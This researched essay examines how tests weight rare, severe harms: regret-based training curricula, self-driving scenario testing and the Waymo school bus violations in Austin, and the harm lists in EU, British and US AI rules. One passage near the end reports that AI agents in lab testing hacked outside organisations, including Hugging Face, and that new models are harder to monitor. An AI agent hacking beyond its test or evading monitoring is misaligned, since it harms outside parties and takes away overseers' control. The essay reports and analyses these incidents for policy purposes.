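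A more basic limitation is that the theory assumes the rewards are right in rare cases. In the mazes this is easy, because a line of code gives a point for reaching the cheese wherever it is. A chatbot's reward may come from human raters or another model, and these are most likely to be wrong about unusual requests. The method gives rare cases more weight, including those where the developer has defined success badly. Suppose raters mistakenly prefer confident answers about a rare disease. A chatbot that gives properly hesitant answers will seem to have high regret on those questions, so the algorithm will train it on more of them and teach it to be confident.

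### Regret that training cannot reduce

The guarantee also weakens when the system can't tell which scenario it is in. Suppose two patients type "my chest hurts" to a chatbot that has to answer at once. One has strained a muscle and the other is having a heart attack. They need different answers, but the chatbot sees the same words, so no policy can reliably give each patient the best one. Some regret will remain however long the chatbot is trained.

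Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show how such cases can dominate a curriculum. They use a T-shaped maze in which the goal is on the left or the right and the system can't see which. Reaching it earns 1 point and missing it loses 1 point. The best policy is to guess, which earns 0 on average and has a regret of 1. The other scenarios are ordinary mazes worth at most 0.9, so their regret never exceeds 0.9. An algorithm that looks for the highest regret will keep choosing T-mazes, where there is nothing left to learn, and leave the ordinary mazes unsolved. The resulting policy still satisfies minimax regret, because its largest regret is as small as it can be.

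The refinement applies the rule in stages. The algorithm first finds a policy that minimises the largest regret. It then fixes the policy's behaviour in the situations that produce that regret, and minimises the largest regret among the remaining scenarios that the system can tell apart from these. It repeats this until no scenarios are left. Beukman and colleagues prove that each stage keeps the original worst-case guarantee and never increases the largest regret among the remaining scenarios.

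They tested the idea in a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. The right lever earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 point. The system can see the answer in some rounds but not in others, and points count ten times as much in the hidden rounds. A system that guesses in a hidden round has a regret of almost 20, while the largest possible regret in a visible round is 2. Ordinary regret-based training therefore concentrated on the hidden rounds, where both methods were right about one time in 64. When the answer was visible, the refined method was always right, while the ordinary one did little better than chance.

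Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to have a lot of unavoidable regret, and note that such regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They expect it to matter more as simulations get more complex and estimates of regret improve. Their method also requires knowing which sequences of events each scenario could produce, which is hard in almost any setting more complicated than a lever game.

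### The space of scenarios and the scale of losses

Whichever rule the algorithm follows, people define the space of scenarios, and the algorithm can't choose a scenario they left out, such as the wet floor in the warehouse example. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantee holds for any mixture of mazes, but only within that space. When the training supply had no mazes with the cheese away from the corner, their regret-based methods could learn the right goal only if the editing program could move the cheese.

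People also have to decide how to compare losses between scenarios, and this decision can matter more than the choice of rule. In the lever game, the hidden rounds dominated training largely because the designers had multiplied the points in those rounds by ten. The robot developer may decide that results on ice should count double, because a robot that slips can knock somebody over. Doubling the scores on ice gives 0 for A, 44 for B and 60 for C. All three rules now pick B, because it has the best average (59.5), the highest worst score (44) and the smallest maximum regret (25).

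The rules also depend on different kinds of comparison. Adding 50 points to every score on ice changes neither the order of the averages nor any of the regrets, because both depend only on differences within each scenario. But it changes the maximin choice from C to B, whose worst score is now 72. A developer who uses maximin therefore has to know whether a score of 30 on ice is as bad as a score of 30 on dry pavement.

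When the scenarios stand for different people, comparing losses across scenarios means comparing how well off those people are. Rigobon's method assumes that one measure of loss applies to everybody, and leaves users to construct that measure. A convenient measure can easily mislead. Developers of language models usually calculate loss per token, so a language that a tokenizer splits into many small fragments, such as Burmese, can look well served because each fragment is easy to predict. A worst-group algorithm would then move training away from that language's speakers even if the model answered them poorly.

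## Rare and severe situations in the testing of self-driving cars

A self-driving car can go a long time without meeting a school bus that has stopped to let children on or off, but when it does, a mistake could kill a child who is not a passenger and had no say in whether the car was there. Frequency, severity and fairness are separate reasons for testing a scenario. The stopped school bus deserves hardly any tests if only frequency matters, but many if the tester also cares how bad a failure would be or who would suffer it.

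### Operating limits and scenario tests

Before testing a car, the developer decides where and when it should drive itself, for example only on certain streets of one city and never in snow. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard definition of the term as the set of operating conditions in which a driving system is specifically designed to function.

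A developer can deal with a dangerous scenario by limiting where and when its cars drive instead of improving them. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in American cities, did this twice in 2026. Its software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo tightened its weather limits while it worked on a remedy. According to another NHTSA recall notice, the software could also let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone, and Waymo responded by restricting freeway driving.

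Developers have two main ways to test self-driving cars. In mile-based testing, they drive the car a very long distance, on real roads or in simulation, and count its failures. Situations come up about as often as they would in ordinary driving. In scenario-based testing, developers set up specific situations in a simulator, on a test track or on a public road. They usually start with a description, such as "another car cuts in". They then choose ranges for the speeds and distances, and pick exact values for each test.

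Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a test of this kind for city driving. For the cut-in, they took 11,701 real examples from a driving dataset and worked out how hard the tested car would have to brake in each possible case to avoid a collision. They rated a case as high-risk if it needed harder braking than about 99% of human drivers had used, and sampled these cases more densely than easier ones. They left out cases that needed harder braking than any human driver in the data had managed. This avoids wasting tests on hopeless cases, but it uses human ability to decide which cases are hopeless, and a car that reacts faster than a person might avoid some of the collisions that were left out.

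The full test had 14 scenarios, which together accounted for 71.5% of crashes in the kind of driving studied. That percentage depends on how often each kind of crash happens, so a rare kind adds almost nothing to it, however badly it injures people. The test was much stricter about the scenarios it did include, because a single collision in any of them failed the car. Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, passed eight of the 14 (six, according to the paper's abstract).

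### Failure-free tests

Suppose a car passes every test. How often might it still fail? If it fails with probability $\theta$ in each independent trial, the chance that it gets through $n$ trials without failing is $(1-\theta)^n$. The largest $\theta$ that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-\theta)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

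The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. The approximation is good unless $n$ is small.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

A car that fails one trial in forty has about an 8% chance of passing a hundred trials in a row. Liu and colleagues put the crash rate of an average human driver at about three per million miles. If each mile counts as a trial, a car would have to drive a million miles without crashing before its developer could rule out, with 95% confidence, that it crashes more often than that. For an event a thousand times rarer, it would have to drive a billion miles. Zhao and colleagues note that the industry largely resists this kind of testing because of its cost and risk, and that testing alone can't demonstrate the extremely high reliability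 self-driving cars need.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and that the failure rate stays the same. Repeating one test at one bus stop a hundred times doesn't give a hundred independent trials. The failure rate can change whenever the developer updates the software, so miles driven with an old version may provide little evidence about the new one.

### What a scenario test can support

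Scenario-based testing gets around the shortage of dangerous events by creating them, but testers then need to know how common each scenario is to draw conclusions about safety on the road. Zhao and colleagues calculate the overall probability of failure in the same way as expected loss, weighting each scenario's probability of failure by its share of real driving. Scenario tests can estimate the probability of failure in each scenario, with a correction if testers chose unusually hard versions of it. But they can't measure those shares, which keep changing with new roads and roadworks.

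A scenario test can therefore support a claim such as "this car hits the pedestrian in fewer than 3% of cases like these". To support a claim about the car's overall safety, the tester also needs good information about how often each kind of situation occurs. Zhao and colleagues stress that completing every scenario on a list doesn't reveal the remaining risk, so it is not by itself a good reason to stop testing.

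Liu and colleagues try to supply the missing frequencies in a separate test. They simulate realistic traffic but make dangerous behaviour by other drivers more common than it really is, then reduce the weight of each dangerous event to match its actual frequency, a technique called importance sampling. They estimate that Autoware.Universe crashes about three times per thousand miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average human driver.

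The technique relies on testers knowing which situations are dangerous. Suppose dangerous cut-ins make up one in 10,000 driving scenarios, and a tester runs 1,000 of them and 1,000 ordinary scenarios. The car crashes in 5% of the cut-ins and never in the ordinary scenarios. Weighted by frequency, the cut-ins contribute five crashes per million scenarios. But 1,000 crash-free runs in ordinary scenarios still leave an upper bound on the crash rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 crashes per million, so most of the remaining uncertainty is about ordinary driving. This matters in practice because over 90% of self-driving car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, according to a finding cited in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

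Developers also use tests to find and fix faults. Zhao and colleagues prove that neither method is always better for this purpose. In an invented example with two faults, a developer can run 10,000 tests, either by sampling ordinary driving at random or by running 100 in each of 100 scenarios.

| | Stopped school buses | Left turns |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving | 0.01% | 20% |
| Failure rate in that scenario | 2% | 0.1% |
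| Chance that random driving reveals the fault | 2% | 86% |
| Chance that scenario tests reveal the fault | 87% | 10% |
| Failures per million scenarios driven | 2 | 200 |

Scenario tests are good at revealing rare faults, while random driving tends to reveal the fault that will cause the most failures. Zhao and colleagues warn that fixing many faults can make little difference to safety. In large IBM software systems, for example, more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years on average. But if a failure at a school bus does more than a hundred times as much harm as a failure on a left turn, the bus fault should be fixed first.

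Dangerous tests mostly take place in simulators, which may not match the road. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which a car has near misses in 17 of 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and in 45 of 2,000 comparable ones in a simulator (2.25%). They want 95% confidence that the gap is under two percentage points. They get 83%, so they would collect more data and then improve the simulator before relying on it. This check works poorly for rare failures. Five hundred road scenarios will probably include none, and a simulator that can't produce the failure will then appear to match the road perfectly.

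### A lower total with one group worse off

Even a perfect estimate of the overall injury rate would leave out how the injuries are divided. Suppose self-driving cars replace many of the ordinary cars in a city, with these effects on injuries per year:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants injured | 100 | 40 | −60% |
| Pedestrians injured | 20 | 25 | +25% |
| Total injured | 120 | 65 | −46% |

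The city has 55 fewer injuries, which is a large improvement. It also has five more injured pedestrians, most of whom got no benefit from the new cars to offset the extra danger. Maximin still favours the new cars if the groups are compared by number of injuries, because the larger number falls from 100 to 40. A rule that no group may become worse off would reject them, but it would also reject a change that prevented 1,000 injuries to occupants and caused one to a pedestrian.

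How good the change is also depends on how severe the injuries are. If 1% of injured occupants and 10% of injured pedestrians die, expected deaths fall only from 3.0 to 2.9, even though injuries fall by 46%. If every injury is equally severe, the change is a loss overall only if a pedestrian's injury counts for more than twelve occupants' injuries. Few people would weight pedestrians that heavily, but many would still want the developer to fix the cars' behaviour around pedestrians before celebrating the lower total.

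Injury counts depend on exposure as well as risk. If streets felt safer and people walked 50% more, 25 injuries would mean a lower risk per mile walked than 20 did before. A fair comparison therefore needs a measure of each group's exposure, which is often harder to get than its injury count.

A developer could easily favor occupants over pedestrians without meaning to. If the developer weighted test scenarios by past injuries, occupants would get 83% of the weight. Further improvements for occupants would then raise the test score much more than equal improvements for pedestrians.

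### School buses in Austin

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past school buses in Austin, Texas, that had stopped with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin Independent School District had video of the violations because it had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October, after a similar incident in Atlanta.

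On 5 November, Waymo wrote to the district that it had updated the software to resolve the problem. By the time the district's lawyer replied on 20 November, the district had documented 19 violations, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, according to Austin ISD, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed to ask whether Waymo had stopped operating at those times and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

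Waymo refused to stop. In early December it announced a voluntary recall and told reporters it believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Waymo had already installed the new software on all 3,067 recalled vehicles, so none had to go to a garage. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo listed 12 related citations and no collisions, and said the update reached the cars gradually between 5 and 17 November. Some of the five violations after Waymo's letter may therefore have involved cars still running the old software.

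That explanation can't account for the violations that came after a test session in early December. The district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes for four hours, and Waymo brought two cars to test and collect data. The district's transportation director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that "another two or three violations" followed. If each car had completed a test every five minutes and never failed, the session would have produced 96 trials. That would put an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate, even if a parking lot were as difficult as a busy street. The district's cameras would soon record more violations by a fleet that passed 3% of the stopped buses it met.

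The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a mistake that involved both a Waymo car's software and a remote worker. On 12 January 2026, the empty car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It sent a prompt to a remote worker in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five vehicles driven by people also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt. By the middle of January, the school district had counted 24 violations by Waymo cars.

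On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the regulator found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo answered that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Both statements can be true if the later incidents were concentrated between November and March. A lack of citations is also weaker evidence where buses have no cameras.

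### Waymo's safety record and the cause of the violations

When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, defended the company by citing its overall record. He said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. *Automated vehicles* (2026), from Britain's Department for Transport, quotes similar figures. Waymo's research found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. A separate study of insurance claims, using Waymo's data, found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles.

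These are very good results, and they don't fit the pattern of the invented city, because pedestrians gained at least as much as anyone. But children boarding a bus are a small share of pedestrians, so a car can be much safer for pedestrians on average and still be worse than human drivers around school buses. All the miles in the British figures were driven before the software release that Waymo blamed for the violations.

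It is not clear how Waymo compared with human drivers at school buses. The safety researcher Phil Koopman roughly estimated that its record was perhaps ten times worse (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*), while Waymo believed that its updated cars were better. The district's cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Waymo's 24 passes over about half a school year would be around 0.7% of the total for that period, so its cars did worse than other drivers if they made up less than 0.7% of the traffic that met stopped buses. The answer also depends on which humans Waymo is compared with. The human average includes the five drivers who passed the bus on 12 January, and the district was asking Waymo to comply with the law, which is a stricter standard.

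Nobody has established that Waymo trained its cars on too few school buses, and the company gave a different explanation in its recall report. It had designed the cars not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. In mid-September, it widely deployed a software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly determined that they were in its way, and drove on. By this account, the problem was a conflict between two rules about buses. But the account is Waymo's own, and the violations after the fix suggest that the explanation was incomplete or that the fix didn't fully work.

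Koopman expects rare situations with unusual rules to be hard for systems that learn to drive entirely from data, since a stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a post. But he warns against guessing the cause before the investigators report. The Safety Board's preliminary account gives no probable cause, and NHTSA opened its new investigation partly to find out why the later incidents happened.

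The evidence about testing is a little stronger. The September release reached public roads with the fault in it, so Waymo either missed the behaviour in its checks or didn't consider it a reason to hold the release back. Koopman asks whether the problem was new or Waymo had failed to notice it earlier. He thinks most of the reports came from Austin because its buses had cameras, whereas in Atlanta someone had to see the violation happen. The 19 violations recorded in Austin and the six in Atlanta therefore don't reliably show where the cars behaved worse.

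Whatever the cause, the district's request raised the question of who should bear the risk until the problem was fixed. Stopping for about eight hours each school day would have left riders without the service during those hours. If Waymo's cars are generally safer than human drivers, stopping might also have led to more injuries elsewhere, because people would have made the same trips in ordinary cars. Continuing exposed children at bus stops to a risk that Waymo had already acknowledged. An estimate of total injuries might favour continuing, but a parent could still ask why children should bear the risk while Waymo worked on a fix. As a middle course, Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars or using online bus-tracking data to avoid the buses.

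### British principles and the UN regulation

The British government has proposed a way to consider particular groups when it decides whether to allow a self-driving vehicle on the road. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles when making this decision. On 17 June 2026, the Department for Transport published ten draft principles for public consultation.

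The draft sets the minimum standard at that of "careful and competent human drivers". The Department considers this higher than the standard of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought it too low for machines that don't get tired. The Department replied that nobody had defined a higher standard that it could measure, and that stricter demands would delay cars that might save lives. Choosing the standard is also a judgement about inductive risk, because it weighs the harm from approving an unsafe car against the harm from keeping a safe one off the road.

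Principle 6 is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety "for all", which includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The draft doesn't define "disproportionate". In the invented city, a 25% rise in pedestrian injuries looks disproportionate next to a 60% fall for occupants, but someone could argue that five extra injuries are in proportion to the 60 prevented. Elsewhere in the consultation, the Department takes a stricter position, that better safety overall should not come at the expense of any group. That would rule out the change in the city however "disproportionate" is defined. If ministers intend the stricter position, it would be clearer to put it in the principle itself.

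Under Principle 7 of the draft statement, vehicles should interact safely with everyone, "particularly those most at risk in the event of a collision", such as pedestrians, cyclists, children and disabled people. In its explanation, the Department instead describes them as the people "most at risk of collision", which refers to frequency rather than severity. These can be different people. Someone who drives all day may be more likely to be in a collision than a child who walks to school, but the child is more likely to die in one. The draft statement's wording is better, because a tester who followed the explanation might give commuters in heavy traffic priority over children.

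Principle 10 is the closest to a rule about scenario distributions. Under it, developers should design vehicles for the territory where the vehicles will operate. Any comparison with human drivers, and any data from them, should come from comparable places and circumstances, and should sufficiently represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. A developer could not simply rely on Waymo's American miles, and the Department warns that those results may not carry over to Britain or to other companies. Because the principle also excludes bad drivers from the benchmark, the five people who drove past the bus in Austin on the morning of 12 January would not count, and a car that did the same could not pass on the grounds that such driving is typical.

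The British standard matches an international one. In June 2026 the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which sets vehicle rules that many countries apply, adopted a regulation on automated driving systems. It requires them to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers will need a safety management system that includes monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform in use. They must also submit a safety case, and assessors will examine whether the simulations, track tests and road tests behind it were adequate. Before the regulation was adopted, the Department expected it to come into force in early 2027. Britain plans to use the regulation to approve types of vehicle, and to apply its own principles when deciding separately whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally.

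Evidence about groups will be hard to find at that stage. The Department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, partly because British trials will be too small to show whether a company has met it. The problem is worse for principle 6, because each group is involved in only some of the collisions. If a million crash-free miles are enough to rule out a crash rate above the human average, and one human crash in ten involves a pedestrian, a developer would need ten million miles without hitting a pedestrian to rule out an above-average rate of pedestrian crashes. For children near school buses it would need far more. The transport secretary will therefore have to rely mostly on scenario tests when first authorising a vehicle. To find out later whether any group has become worse off, the transport secretary will have to rely on the annual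 review of the fleet's performance that the Act requires.

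## Which risks and harms safety evaluations count

Testers of a general-purpose AI model first have to decide which harms to look for. The same model might help somebody plan an attack, rank job applicants unfairly or give a parent bad medical advice, and nobody has time to test for everything.

Developers, regulators and researchers decide which harms a safety evaluation counts when they list the risks, write test prompts (requests given to the model) for each risk, and choose the people who judge whether an answer is harmful. Any of these choices can exclude a harm, but leaving a risk off the list excludes it most completely, because nobody then writes prompts or judges answers for it.

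### How discrimination moved through the European drafts

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other firms build on the model.

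The Act leaves others to decide which risks meet this definition. The details are in a Code of Practice, a voluntary document companies can follow to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote the Code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

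The drafters changed their treatment of discrimination twice. In the second draft, of December 2024, they put large-scale illegal discrimination on the compulsory list, alongside cyberattacks, mass manipulation, the loss of human oversight, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, according to Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*. In the third draft, dated 11 March 2025 in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), they moved discrimination to an optional list. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* called this optional list "shockingly broad". The list also included privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material, the environment and democratic processes.

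In the final text of July 2025, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, specify four risks that every signatory must assess:

- helping people to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or to cause accidents of these kinds
- loss of control, meaning "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model"
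- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do

Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks. They first list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples that they "will draw upon", including non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare and concentration of power. They then analyse each risk and decide whether it is systemic, using three "essential characteristics" that the drafters took from the Act's definition. Only risks that qualify get their own scenarios, model evaluations and estimates, much like the first four.

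Suppose a developer considers the risk that its model will rank women too low when recruiters use it to rank applicants. The first essential characteristic of a systemic risk is that it is specific to high-impact capabilities. A much weaker model can also rank women too low, so the developer could conclude that the risk isn't systemic and stop assessing it, however many applicants the model affects. Another developer might notice that the Code lists "discriminatory bias" among the possible sources of systemic risk and continue the assessment, and both could say they had followed the procedure.

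The final text is somewhat stricter than the third draft because signatories now have to consider discrimination, but they still decide whether to test for it.

### Leaving discrimination to downstream firms

The drafters gave several reasons for the change. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique by the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), quotes them as writing that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". *Civil society's urgent warning*, an open letter from 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and others, reports that the drafters also said risks to rights show up more clearly in finished products, so the downstream firms that build those products are better placed to deal with them.

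A recruitment company knows which jobs and applicants its AI product handles, but the model's developer usually doesn't. Preferring fluent French speakers can be fair when hiring a receptionist in Lyon but unfair when hiring warehouse workers. A developer that tests its model on invented applications will miss many such distinctions.

But dependence on later use isn't a sufficient reason to drop a risk, or the drafters would have had to drop most of the four specified risks too. A biological attack needs a person with materials and a laboratory, and a cyberattack needs a target. A better question is who can detect and fix the problem.

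Developers are better placed than their customers to test for some kinds of discrimination. Suppose a model shortlists 30% of men and 27% of equally qualified women. A recruitment firm that checks 200 past applications from each group probably won't detect the gap, because its margin of error is about nine percentage points. The developer could run 20,000 applications from each group and reduce the margin to about 0.9 points. If 500 firms use the model, the gap affects applicants to all of them, and it would be wasteful for each firm to repeat the large test. Even a firm that found the gap couldn't retrain the model, so it could only work around the fault or buy a different model.

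The third draft gave downstream firms more of the responsibility without much of the evidence they would need. CDT pointed out that developers had to document their measures for detecting bias in training data but didn't have to disclose those measures to the firms using the model.

CDT also went through the other laws that the drafters relied on:

| Law | What it offers | Gap that CDT found |
|---|---|---|
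| AI Act's rules for high-risk systems | Risk management, checks for bias in data, and assessments of effects on rights by some users | Many products aren't high-risk, and a product's maker must manage only the risks that it can reasonably reduce itself |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Limits on the use of personal data | Whether a particular model falls under it depends on a case-by-case assessment |
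| Digital Services Act | Assessment of risks to fundamental rights | Applies only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Digital Markets Act | Duties for designated "gatekeeper" companies | Contains no duty to assess risks to rights |

Ordinary equality law fills part of the gap, since it forbids employers to discriminate, whatever software they use. But applicants first have to find out that they were discriminated against, and employers seldom say in a rejection letter that they used a model.

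The gap has widened in one respect since CDT wrote. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, the most relevant of these laws, to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights also starts in December 2027, and that the Commission is still consulting on a template for it. The law that was supposed to address discrimination downstream will therefore not be fully in force for at least sixteen months after enforcement of the duties on advanced models began.

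The drafters turned out to be right in another respect. The third draft also made it optional to assess the risks of sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, which alarmed the signatories of the open letter. The EU has since banned AI systems that generate such content, with effect from 2 December 2026. A ban is stronger than a duty to assess a risk, although this one takes effect almost seventeen months after the final Code.

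### What the Act's definition allows

The drafters also had a legal reason that is harder to dismiss. They read the Act as covering only risks that come from high-impact capabilities. In a statement accompanying the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, the chairs and vice-chairs call this the core of the definition. They want the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies.

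In March 2025, legislators who had negotiated the Act objected in a cross-party letter. According to *Civil society's urgent warning*, it came from representatives of both the European Parliament and the Spanish presidency of the EU Council. They argued that the drafters had confused the question of which models the rules cover with the question of which risks providers should assess. A model's capabilities help to decide whether it is covered, but once it is, its provider should assess all the large-scale risks it poses, including risks to fundamental rights. Similarly, a law could apply only to lorries over 20 tonnes and still require their owners to check the brakes, even though small cars have brakes too.

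It isn't clear that the legislators wrote the Act this way, though it would be a sensible way to write a law. The Act's definition of systemic risk requires the risk itself, not only the model, to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) are critical of the Code in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, but they too conclude that large-scale discrimination may fall outside the definition. They attribute much of the problem to the Act. They note that finance researchers think of systemic risk mainly as failures that spread between institutions, and much less as a property of any one institution. In that sense, a mediocre model used in thousands of recruitment systems could be a systemic risk.

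On the other side, the definition mentions fundamental rights, and CDT points out that the Act's explanatory recitals give harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. It would be strange for legislators to give an example that their own definition always excluded. CDT also cites research finding that larger models can be more prejudiced against African American English, a dialect associated with Black Americans, even as they get better at understanding it. So at least one form of discrimination may grow with capability, which partly supports the critics, though a risk can grow with capability without being specific to the most advanced models.

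The drafters' test is also difficult to apply consistently. Hacker and colleagues question whether large-scale manipulation is any more specific to the most advanced models than discrimination is. People have used weaker models to write propaganda for years. The drafters could answer that a more capable model is probably more persuasive but doesn't obviously discriminate more. But the test then prioritizes harms for being new rather than large, so a harm that weaker models already cause stays off the compulsory list however common it becomes.

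### The Code since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself, require changes, withdraw a model from the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* said beforehand that the Commission would still begin with technical discussions and use these powers where those were not enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk.

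The best-known enquiries are about incidents in the AI companies' own testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Uuk reports that by November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

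All of these questions belong to two of the four specified risks, cyber offence and loss of control. This is weak evidence that regulators are neglecting discrimination, because they were responding to events and the full text of the August requests is not public. But a three-point gap in shortlisting, unlike hacking, won't come to a regulator's attention unless someone looks for it. Under the Code, that search depends on whether the developer has classed the gap as a systemic risk.

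The Commission may read the duties more broadly than the drafters did. Its August notice, published the day after enforcement started, lists the four specified risks as examples of large-scale harm and adds "threats to fundamental rights". The Code is voluntary and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance, so the AI Office could tell a signatory that its list of systemic risks was too short. In November, the Act's advisory forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT's European branch as one of its two co-chairs, which gives a critic of the drafts a formal position from which to press for a broader reading.

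### Damage thresholds in California and New York

American legislators have used numbers to define which harms matter. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk". A risk qualifies if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user.

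The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set a higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments, agreed with the governor, brought the act closer to California's law.

If these thresholds were exchange rates, which the legislators presumably didn't intend, California's would equate one death or serious injury with $20 million of property damage, and New York's original version would equate it with $10 million. The requirement that the harm come from a single incident probably matters more than either number. If a model's bad advice about drug doses seriously injured one patient in each of 2,000 hospitals, the total would be forty times California's threshold, but no single incident would come near it. Discrimination can't qualify at all, because it kills nobody and damages no property. The European Code is much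 broader in this respect, despite its critics' complaints.

People can agree on whether a harm exceeds a numerical threshold, which makes it easier for a regulator to enforce a duty and for a company to know when the duty applies. But the legislators still had to choose which harms to count, and deaths and financial losses are easier to count than violations of rights.

The companies' own lists are similar. Many developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The open letter's signatories looked at the frameworks that the Code's drafters had drawn on and found that only one made a serious attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse content. Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. The signatories were responding to the argument that the Code should be easy to follow because many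 companies already had such a framework. If the drafters base their list on what companies already do, the companies have in effect chosen what regulators will judge them on.

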